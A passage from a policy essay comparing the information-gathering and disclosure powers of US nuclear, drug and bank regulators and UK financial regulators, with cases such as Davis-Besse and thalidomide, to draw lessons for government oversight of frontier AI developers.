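The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, can order an engineer to testify, and it publishes most of what its inspectors find. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. Industry fees covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget in 2004, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. METR avoids money from AI companies to protect its independence, but industry funding is less of a threat to the NRC's independence because a company that dislikes a finding still has to pay its fees.

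### What inspectors can demand

The NRC's powers come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. Section 161 lets the NRC summon anyone to testify under oath or produce documents. It also lets the NRC require reports, records and inspections. Under section 182, the NRC can demand further written statements at any time before a licence expires, and a reactor's operator must swear to them.

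The NRC applies these powers through its rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Under section 50.70, reproduced by FindLaw, a plant must let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities. It must also give resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plant, a rent-free office with "visual and acoustic privacy". Once these inspectors have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules, they get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

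Nuclear inspectors' access is close to the employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR in 2026, except that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a nuclear plant must admit inspectors for as long as it holds a licence. When the NRC wrote the rule, a commenter objected that it allowed unreasonable searches, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision against warrantless workplace inspections. The NRC replied that all licensees had "consented in advance to lawful inspections". The compulsory access therefore rests on a form of consent, which a company gives once and can withdraw only by giving up the plant. Frontier developers need no licence to train a model, so a law that sent inspectors into their offices could not rely on the same argument.

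Under Section 50.54(f), every reactor licence requires its holder to answer the NRC's information requests under oath. According to NRC guidance, the oath is mainly meant to make signers more aware of their legal duty to tell the truth. Before sending a request, the NRC must show that the safety issue justifies the burden of answering, though its *Conditions of licenses* exempts requests that check compliance with existing requirements.

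Section 50.9 requires a plant's statements to the NRC, and the records it must keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It also gives a plant two working days to report anything it has identified as having a significant implication for public safety. Under the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), a plant breaks this reporting duty only if it has already recognised the information as significant, so a plant that never investigates an odd reading may have nothing to report.

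### Fines, orders and the licence

In 2004 the NRC could fine a plant up to $120,000 per violation per day. It can also refer cases to the Justice Department for prosecution. Its strongest sanction is control of the licence, because a company can't lawfully run a reactor without one, can't move the reactor abroad, and earns nothing while the reactor is idle. The NRC can change or suspend a licence by its own order, whereas a subpoena may need a court to enforce it.

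Section 186 of the Act, also codified in the U.S. Code, lets the NRC revoke a licence for a material false statement or for breaking its rules. The NRC can then take back the nuclear fuel. If public safety urgently requires it, the NRC may also enter the plant and run it, compensating the owner.

By 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years: Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep on duty. It came close to ordering a second shutdown in 2001, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

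### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

A reactor like the one at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel with a bolted lid, called the vessel head, that is six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the machinery that controls the nuclear reaction. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle break off, and the reactor's highly pressurized cooling water would then escape through the hole.

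In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of similar reactors. They had 30 days to say how they would inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why their reactors were safe without an inspection. The bulletin required an answer but not an inspection. All the operators of the most susceptible reactors sent plans to inspect by 31 December, except those of Davis-Besse and one other reactor.

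FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March 2002. NRC staff doubted that this was safe. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager had accepted that Davis-Besse probably did too. NRC rules forbid any leak from that part of a reactor. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown on that ground, and nobody could get the proof without shutting the reactor down, a situation GAO called a Catch-22.

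The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to dissuade it from issuing the order. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. Until then it would run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came off. The NRC accepted within days.

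The threat of an order had led the company to agree overnight to shut down six weeks earlier, but the other terms were poor. One NRC official dismissed the company's measures as "window dressing", because running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff valued the emergency operator, but later learned that this person would also have regular duties.

The NRC also relied on a risk estimate, which put the chance of a nozzle failure that let out coolant at about 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The NRC's written assessment put the risk for the extra seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, although scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. The auditors' consultants thought the estimate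 was so uncertain that its value was questionable. Even taken at face value, it exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

In September the NRC staff had concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were applying. GAO found no record of how FirstEnergy's offer changed that conclusion, or of the meeting at which the NRC made its decision. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year later. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had decided largely to spare the company money. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the disagreement. If the inspector general was right, the NRC was reluctant to impose the cost of closing the plant even though it had the power to do so. Fear of losing access can't explain that reluctance, because FirstEnergy could not withdraw the NRC's access.

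### The hole and the missed signs

Once the reactor was off, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head. Boric acid is dissolved in the cooling water to help control the reaction, and it can corrode ordinary steel. Under the deposits, the workers found three cracked nozzles and, in March 2002, a hole the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the head to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

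The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, with NRC inspectors stationed at the plant. They had seen plenty of signs:

- The reactor was losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks after repairs in 1999, compared with 0.06 or less a few years earlier. The NRC's limit was one gallon.
- Staff had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. They had seldom needed to before.
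- Acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also picked up particles of rust.
- During the 2000 refuelling, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed a resident inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember it, but said he would not have thought it significant.

The NRC's inspectors at the FirstEnergy plant had access to the signs but did not know what they meant, and the specialists who might have known never heard about them. The plant produced several hundred problem reports a month. The NRC's regional office had vacancies and considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it concentrated on plants with worse reputations. An AI evaluator inside a developer could similarly fail to recognize a warning sign in a large set of transcripts, even if the company shared them freely.

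The NRC's reporting rules made matters worse. Inspectors had mentioned the leaks, acid and rust in several reports before 2000. In 2000, a new oversight system restricted reports to issues of more than minor significance, and because the leakage was below the legal limit, inspectors stopped discussing it in their reports. A later estimate put the leak from the nozzle beside the hole at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. Publishing only significant findings keeps reports readable, but it hides small anomalies that outside experts might have understood better than the inspectors did.

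### From inspection to public report

At the end of an NRC inspection, the inspectors tell the plant's managers their preliminary findings at an exit meeting. The managers can correct mistakes and point out trade secrets. The NRC then writes and publishes a report that rates each finding by its importance to safety (green, white, yellow or red, in rising order). Before a serious rating becomes final, the company can argue its case at a conference or in writing.

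NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) recounts how the Davis-Besse finding took this route. A special inspection team reported on 3 May 2002, about two months after workers found the hole. A follow-up report in October listed ten apparent violations. In February 2003 the NRC proposed a red rating for FirstEnergy's failure to control acid corrosion and correct known problems. The company said in April that it did not contest the rating, and the NRC made it final in May. The NRC did not propose a fine until April 2005, after a separate investigation into whether the company had acted wilfully. By then the public had been able to read about the damage for almost three years.

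The company's reply to such a notice also becomes public. The NRC told FirstEnergy to mark any private, proprietary or security-sensitive passages and supply a second copy without them. The NRC decides whether to accept a claim that something is proprietary, whereas Anthropic made the redactions in METR's autumn assessment of the company. In its reply, FirstEnergy admitted many of the violations and paid the fine. It declined to address the accusation of wilfulness, saying that the accusation appeared in the covering letter but not in the formal notice (FENOC, the company's operating arm).

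The NRC protects security information more tightly. It withholds most details of its inspections of guards, barriers and computer defences, so residents may learn that a plant had a security problem without learning what it was.

Davis-Besse also led to public criticism of the regulator. The inspector general and Congress's auditors both published reports, and an NRC task force made 51 recommendations. In a letter about the auditors' draft, the NRC complained that the draft did not give "a balanced perspective" (NRC 2004). The NRC wanted the auditors to acknowledge how heavily it must rely on plants for complete and accurate information. The auditors added a passage on the plants' duty to provide this information, but warned the NRC against relying too much on that duty.

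Two orders that President Trump signed in 2025 reduced the NRC's independence by giving the White House review of its major rules. They also directed the NRC to lighten its reactor oversight. Neither order repealed the duties described here. As of June 2026, the NRC's newer licensing rules repeat the duties to give sworn answers and accurate information (eCFR's *Information requests* and eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*).

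### The price of false answers

FirstEnergy had answered the bulletin, as the law required, but some of its answers were false. In letters to the NRC in autumn 2001, it argued that earlier inspections showed the reactor was safe. Staff had neither cleaned nor inspected the whole vessel head in 2000, although the plant's records indicated that they had. A regional administrator said in a press release from NRC (2006) that the agency "would have taken immediate action to shut down the plant" had it known that the reactor was leaking.

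The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history at the time. It divided the sum as follows:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a forbidden leak, May 2000 to February 2002 | $5,000,000 |
| Keeping false records of the cleaning and inspection | $110,000 |
| Restarting without finding and correcting the cause of the acid deposits | $110,000 |
| Failing to complete the required cleaning and inspection | $110,000 |
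| Giving false or incomplete answers to the 2001 bulletin | $120,000 |

At the daily maximum, the fine for the leak alone would have come to about $75 million. The NRC said that it fines plants to deter violations rather than to punish, and that FirstEnergy had already lost a great deal from the long shutdown. The company paid $120,000 for misleading the regulator about the state of the reactor, which was the most the law allowed for one such violation on one day. A company weighing that fine against the cost of an early shutdown might well have taken the risk.

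The lie also led to criminal cases. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges while a company keeps to agreed terms. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The sum reflected what the company had earned by delaying the inspection, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. Juries later convicted both employees, neither of whom went to prison, and acquitted the contractor. The NRC barred three former managers from the nuclear industry for five years and an engineer for one.

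The NRC would not let the plant restart until FirstEnergy had replaced the vessel head, changed the plant's management and persuaded inspectors that staff now put safety before production. That took until March 2004. The shutdown cost the company about $640 million, far more than either penalty and more than a hundred times the NRC's fine. FirstEnergy would have had to pay for a new vessel head anyway, but it also had to fix its management because the NRC controlled the restart.

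The NRC's powers did not get it the truth in 2001, when the agency most needed it, but they let the NRC find out afterwards what had happened, publish the findings and keep the reactor shut down until the company had changed. A developer that misled the US institute about a model could also face prosecution, since lying to a federal agency can be a crime even when the answer is voluntary. But the institute issues no licence that it could suspend, and it couldn't keep the model off the market while it investigated.

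### The industry's confidential reviews

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that run American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

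INPO does not publish its grades or reports, on the theory that engineers will admit more to colleagues if what they say won't be made public. It can still put pressure on weak performers, because chief executives learn how their plants compare with others and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The NRC's staff can also read the reports.

INPO's reviews may well get franker answers than a government inspector would, but outsiders have no good way to check because they can't compare the grades with what later went wrong at the plants. The reviews did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. INPO has an advantage over private AI evaluators because its members all own reactors, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the others. It also works alongside a regulator, the NRC, that publishes its findings, so residents near a plant can read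 those even if INPO's stay secret. People who want to know what METR saw inside Anthropic have no second inspector to consult.

### When the public can demand the files

INPO also gave the NRC reports on safety incidents at plants, on condition that the NRC did not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal agencies' records, subject to exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. The dispute was over the meaning of "confidential".

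Under a 1974 decision, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information the government had compelled suppliers to provide. It adopted a test that was easier to meet for volunteered information, which was confidential if the supplier would customarily keep it from the public. INPO customarily kept its reports from the public, so they stayed secret.

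The court reasoned that a company required to hand over its files will do so even if they become public, but one that provides them voluntarily may stop. Critical Mass objected that the NRC could have compelled these reports, and that agencies and companies might now agree to call information voluntary to hide it. The majority answered that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way releases the most information. Four of the eleven judges dissented, in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg. They wanted courts to keep asking whether disclosure would do harm, instead of accepting a company's custom of keeping information private as sufficient reason to withhold it.

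For 27 years the decision gave companies a reason to volunteer information rather than wait for an order. The Supreme Court removed much of that incentive in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for records of how much food-stamp money each shop received, and a grocers' trade group fought the release. The Court rejected the substantial competitive harm test. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required the government to show some genuine harm.

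Companies can now claim much the same protection for compelled information that *Critical Mass* gave to volunteered information. Whether the agency promised secrecy may therefore matter more than whether it compelled the information. The NRC told FirstEnergy in advance that its reply would be public. Such notice makes it hard for a company to claim that it expected secrecy for anything it did not mark as confidential.

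The US institute's unpublished agreements with developers very probably promise confidentiality. If so, an internal safety test or design document that Anthropic or OpenAI volunteers would almost certainly be exempt from disclosure, provided the company had kept it private. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, unless another law forbids its release. A requester could argue that release would cause no such harm, but that argument would not be strong against a developer with close rivals. A company cannot claim the exemption for any figure it has published in a system card.

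Requesters may be unable to get the model itself. If testers use it through the developer's servers, the institute may never hold a copy, and an agency can't release a record it doesn't have. The institute's own scores are the best target for a request, because Exemption 4 covers information the government obtains from a company but generally not information it produces itself. A score that revealed something confidential about the model could still be exempt, and the institute could claim other exemptions for classified work or internal deliberations.

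Compulsory powers would let the institute demand a developer's internal tests, but after *Argus Leader* those tests could stay as secret as if the developer had volunteered them. To publish them over the developer's objection, the institute would also need a law lifting the Trade Secrets Act's ban on disclosure.

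## Drug regulators' powers and the secrecy of rejected applications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets far more information about an unreleased medicine than the US institute can demand about an unreleased AI model. But until 2025, the FDA usually let companies decide how much to tell the public about a drug's rejection.

### Approval as a lever

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids companies to put a new drug on the interstate market without the FDA's approval. The application must include "full reports" of the company's studies of whether the drug is safe and works, along with the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. FDA rules also require any other relevant data the company has, from any source, so the company can't lawfully leave out failed trials.

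The FDA has long lacked a general power to issue subpoenas, but it doesn't need one to obtain a drug company's studies. A company may withhold them, but then it can't sell the drug. Nor can it rely on gaps in its evidence, because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to refuse a drug that has not been adequately tested. A company therefore gains nothing by not checking whether its drug damages the liver, since the FDA can withhold approval until the company checks. The operator of a nuclear plant, by contrast, does not have to report a problem it never looked for.

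The thalidomide case shows how much a reviewer can do when the applicant bears the burden of proof. In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative popular in Europe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the safety evidence was poor and told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly for over a year, and asked about nerve damage after reading about it in a British medical journal. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey knew nothing about birth defects when she first objected, but she could still delay the drug because Merrell had to satisfy her that it was safe. A tester at the US institute with similar doubts about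 a model could ask for more data, but the developer could launch the model while she waited.

Congress strengthened the law in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and by ending automatic approval when the FDA missed a deadline.

### Inspections and what becomes public

Section 704 of the Act lets FDA inspectors enter a drug factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. In plants that make prescription drugs, they can examine and copy records that bear on whether the products comply with the law. They may not demand financial, pricing or most personnel records. Refusing entry or access to the records is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Since 2012 the law has also treated a factory's drugs as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if its owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. Inspectors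 also visit clinics that ran a company's trials and compare patients' records with what the company reported.

Inspectors who see possible violations list them on Form 483, which they hand to the plant's managers before leaving. The list is not the FDA's final view. If the company replies within 15 working days, the FDA normally considers the reply before deciding what to do next. In serious cases it sends a warning letter, which describes the violations and asks for a plan to correct them. The letter carries no fine, but the FDA may refuse to approve new drugs from the plant until the company has fixed the problems. It can also ask a court to stop production.

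The public gets to see these documents at different times:

| Document | When the public can read it |
|---|---|
| Form 483 | On request under the Freedom of Information Act; the FDA posts some itself |
| Full inspection report | On request, normally once the FDA has closed the inspection |
| Warning letter | The FDA posts it online, usually within weeks |
| Review file of an approved drug | Within 30 days of approval if the active ingredient is new; for other drugs, after repeated requests |
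| Rejection letter | Before 2025, normally only if the FDA later approved the drug |

The FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from all of these records. In a warning letter, it may black out the name of a product or a step in a process, but not the name of the company. Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA routinely publishes bad news about the plants it inspects. In October 2026 it said it would also work on disclosing more inspection records, as Studna reports in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (2026).

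Even these powers don't reliably expose a company that lies. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former executive of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company had invented test data. The FDA had already approved many Ranbaxy products. It didn't block imports of more than 30 of them until 2008, and in 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of the company's plants. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The FDA needed an insider to learn of the fraud, but it could then act against factories in India by keeping their drugs out of the American market.

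### The confidential rejection letter

When the FDA decides it can't approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the reasons. The FDA proposed these letters in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug; Complete Response Letter* (2004), to replace separate "approvable" and "not approvable" letters, and began using them in August 2008. A complete response letter often explains what the company could do to win approval, so the drug may still be approved later.

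FDA regulations kept these letters secret by treating even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential unless it was already public. Even then, the FDA generally released none of the data before approval, although it could publish a summary for a public meeting of its outside advisers. Two criminal laws also restrict what officials can disclose: the Trade Secrets Act, which also binds the US institute, and section 301(j) of the drug Act, which covers trade secrets that the FDA obtains through its own powers.

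The company could reveal the rejection, describe it selectively or say nothing. Securities law limited these choices somewhat, because a listed company may not mislead its investors. In 2012 FDA staff recommended that AVEO Pharmaceuticals run another trial of its kidney-cancer drug. Investors learned of this the next spring, when the FDA published papers for an advisory meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused AVEO of misleading them, and in 2016 the company agreed to pay $4 million. If the FDA had not called that meeting, the recommendation might have stayed private for much longer.

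In 2010 the FDA's transparency task force proposed disclosing each rejection along with the rejection letter, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Drug companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency during President Trump's first term, also favoured publishing the letters but gave up the idea. He later said that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them, not opposition from industry.

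### What companies left out

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, published a study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that measured how well companies' press releases conveyed the contents of complete response letters. They divided 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into their separate reasons for refusal, sorted the reasons by subject, and looked for a matching statement in the company's announcement.

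The 61 rejection letters contained 687 reasons, and the companies' press releases reflected 93 of them, or 14 per cent. Companies issued no release for 11 of the letters, and 13 other releases matched none of the FDA's reasons, so in 24 cases the public learned nothing from the company about why the FDA had rejected the application. In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the companies mentioned it.

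Companies disclosed only 52 of the 341 reasons concerning safety or efficacy, about 15 per cent, which was little better than the 41 of 346 other reasons, about 12 per cent. This separate comparison is useful because a simple count of all reasons can be unfair, since a company that admits one fatal flaw but omits ten complaints about labelling will score badly. Companies more often disclosed one important point, the need for a new clinical trial, which they mentioned in releases for 19 of the 32 letters that called for one.

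Some companies were candid. Zealand Pharma had already released much of the detail about its drug's rejection when the FDA published it, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*. But before publication, only the FDA and the companies had the letters, so investors and patients couldn't tell which companies were being candid, and outsiders couldn't check the study either.

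AI developers are in a similar position when they describe a government institute's private results in their system cards. Nobody has published a comparison of system cards with the institutes' full reports, and AI developers may summarise more faithfully than drug companies did. Still, the drug companies left out most of the bad news even though the FDA knew what they were omitting.

### The releases of 2025

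On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and called the release "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) point out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that all the letters concerned applications the FDA had later approved, and that most were already in the public files of those drugs. Ropes & Gray made the same criticism in *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025). The release made the letters easier to find but revealed little about drugs that had failed.

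The FDA made the more important change on 4 September, when it released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them. This was the first time the public could read such letters for drugs the FDA had not later approved. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) gives this date for the announcement and calls it a significant change of policy. The FDA said it would make its usual redactions but leave in the companies' names. BioSpace described many of the September letters as heavily redacted.

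The FDA cited as its authority Executive Order 14303, in which Trump told agencies to release scientific information likely to affect important public policies or private decisions. But an executive order can't repeal a statute or, by itself, rewrite a regulation. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own rules and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies change their rules (RAPS's *Expert*). The FDA's later conduct gives her argument some support. In April 2026 Commissioner Marty Makary asked Congress to authorise the releases explicitly. By July the FDA was also planning a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential (Eglovitch, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, 2026). BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) describes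 the planned rule as the legal foundation the policy had lacked, although an agency may want a clearer law even when it thinks it already has one.

Also in April, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a formal petition against the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that the releases violated laws protecting confidential information and could harm companies' competitive position. It cited letters, including those to Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics, in which it said the FDA had failed to black out sensitive material, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. The firm asked the FDA to let companies comment on redactions before it posts a letter. The request is reasonable, since nuclear plant operators get a similar chance to mark trade secrets in their replies and the regulator still decides what to publish.

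The FDA quietly stopped posting rejection letters that April, and officials confirmed this only in July. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted a new batch. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* counts 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing 'commitment to transparency'* (2026) counts 16. A government spokesperson then said the FDA would keep publishing "appropriately redacted" letters (Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters*).

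The policy seemed to falter again in the autumn, when *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported on 12 November that the releases had apparently stopped. But the FDA sent rejections to Summit Therapeutics on 13 November and to Capricor Therapeutics a week later, and both letters were on its website by 2 December (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*). The FDA was therefore publishing at least some new rejections in early December, though its leadership was changing again. Makary had left in May, and his acting replacement, Kyle Diamantas, was about to leave (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*).

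Companies can no longer veto the release of a rejection letter. The FDA's leaders now control publication and have used that power erratically. A new commissioner could probably stop publishing the letters without any change in law, because no statute requires prompt publication.

### What publication changed

Capricor's case helps show whether a reviewer can embarrass the companies it reviews without losing their cooperation. In September 2025, the FDA published its first rejection of Capricor's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The company complained that it had received no warning and that the FDA had misread its data, but it submitted the treatment for another review and received a second rejection in November 2026. Capricor needed FDA approval to sell the treatment in the United States, whereas an AI developer with a similar complaint could stop sending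 models to the US institute.

The publication of rejection letters has also changed what some companies disclose voluntarily. In February 2026 Disc Medicine released its rejection letter with its own announcement, and its chief executive told investors that the company was proud to be part of the new standard (BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). This is only one example, but companies have a clear incentive to be candid, because a misleading press release is risky if investors may soon read the letter.

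Outsiders can also use the letters to judge the FDA. After it rejected Replimune's melanoma drug in July 2025, 22 experts who had taken part in the trial answered its criticisms and defended the trial's design. They had a stake in the trial and may have been wrong, but readers can now compare their reply with the letter. But officials who know that investors will read a letter may write more cautiously, and companies might get less useful advice from it.

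### How far AI resembles a drug

A drug application covers a particular product at a stated dose for a stated condition. The company and the FDA can usually agree before a trial on the endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked. They don't always agree on how good the result must be. Summit and the FDA both knew how to measure overall survival, but Summit complained that the FDA wanted its lung-cancer drug to show a statistically significant improvement in it, which no approved treatment in the same setting had shown.

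A general-purpose model has no specific intended use comparable to the condition a drug treats. People may use the same model to write a school essay, run a company's servers or attack them, and its developer can't list every use, let alone run a trial for each. Evaluators also haven't agreed on an endpoint for testing whether a model would deceive its supervisors. An AI regulator that copied section 505 would have to define "safe" before a developer could prove that its model was safe, and a vague definition would give officials wide discretion over who may sell. Drugs have unreviewed uses too, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never considered, but the FDA's review starts from a use that can be tested.

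Drugs also change more slowly than AI models. The FDA approves a particular formula and manufacturing process, and a company needs the agency's agreement for major changes. AI developers adjust models and safeguards up to launch and afterwards. The FDA usually aims to review a drug with a new active ingredient within about ten months of accepting the application, by which time a frontier model might well be out of date.

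These are strong objections to a drug-style safety test, but they matter less for a duty to hand over information. A law could require developers to file full reports of their own safety tests before release without setting a standard that the results must meet. Such a law would be much milder than the licensing that Trump's 2026 order ruled out. It would also be weaker than section 505, because a regulator with no standard to apply could not delay a launch over a test that the developer had never run. Kelsey could delay Merrell's drug over missing tests only because the law required proof of safety.

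A rule that applied only at the point of sale would also fail to cover earlier use, as the thalidomide case showed. While Merrell's application was pending, the company gave the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental product, and some pregnant women took it. Congress responded by tightening control of drug trials. A company must now file its plans with the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial. A developer's internal use of an unreleased model resembles the trial stage, so a law based on drug approval would need a similar rule to cover it.

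Disclosure may also harm an AI developer more than it harms a drug company. Patents protect most new medicines, and when a drug has a new active ingredient, American law usually stops competitors from relying on its maker's data to win approval for a copy for at least five years. A rival can therefore read the published trial results and still be unable to sell the drug. AI developers rely much more on secrecy to protect their training methods, so a regulator that published their technical files as freely as the FDA publishes those of approved drugs could give competitors much of what the developers had paid to develop.

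## Bank examiners' powers and the secrecy of their reports

American bank examiners can read almost any record in a bank, but the law keeps secret most of what they write about the bank. A bank may not publish its own examination report, unlike a drug company, which was always free to publish its rejection letter.

Three federal agencies divide the work of examining banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, examines state-chartered banks that join it and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers of failed banks up to a limit, examines most other insured banks.

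### What examiners can demand

Section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets the Comptroller's examiners investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. Unlike the law on drug factories, section 481 makes no exception for financial or personnel records. Section 1820, in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, gives the FDIC's examiners similar powers. It also requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round, often in the bank's own offices.

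The examiners can trace a bank's money into its affiliates, which are companies under common ownership with the bank. If an affiliate refuses to answer, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day. That is trivial for a large bank, but under section 481 a national bank could also forfeit its right to do business. Ignoring a regulator's subpoena is a crime. The statute in Justia's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023) sets a prison term of up to five years for anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination. Banks seldom risk these penalties, because they need the regulators' approval for mergers and can't easily operate without deposit insurance, which the FDIC can withdraw.

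### Britain's outside experts

Britain's two main financial regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. Under section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, either can require a firm in writing to supply information or documents within a reasonable time. An officer with written authorisation can require the firm to supply them without delay. The power also covers formerly regulated firms and companies in the same group.

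A regulator may have the right to see everything but lack the staff or expertise to make sense of it. Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets it order a report by a "skilled person", usually a consulting, accounting or law firm. The regulator may appoint the skilled person itself or tell the regulated firm to appoint one the regulator approves. The regulated firm and its suppliers must give the skilled person all reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so.

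The FCA used section 166 in 31 cases in 2025/26. It set the scope of every review, and the firms paid an average of £2.5 million for each review completed that year. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 of the 31 cases. An expert who hopes for more work from the firm may be tempted to treat it leniently, though the FCA limits this risk because it controls the scope and can reject a candidate. An AI regulator with this power could send an outside evaluator to a developer that had not invited one.

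Under *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* of the Act, if a firm refuses to comply, a court can punish it and its directors as if they were in contempt. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information faces up to two years in prison.

The Act is much less helpful to a regulator that wants to publish. In January 2014 the FCA appointed the consulting firm Promontory under section 166 to investigate how the Global Restructuring Group, a unit of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), had treated struggling small businesses. The FCA published a short summary of Promontory's findings in November 2016 and longer ones later, but not the report itself. It showed the report to two barristers advising the House of Commons Treasury Committee so that someone outside the FCA could judge whether its summary was fair.

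In February 2018 the committee demanded the whole report. In the FCA's *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)* (2018), Andrew Bailey, then its chief executive, explained that section 348 of the Act made it a crime to disclose the report without the consent of everyone who had supplied information for it and everyone whom the information concerned. By then the only consents still missing were from people other than RBS and Promontory. The FCA also had to let anyone criticised in the report reply before disclosing it.

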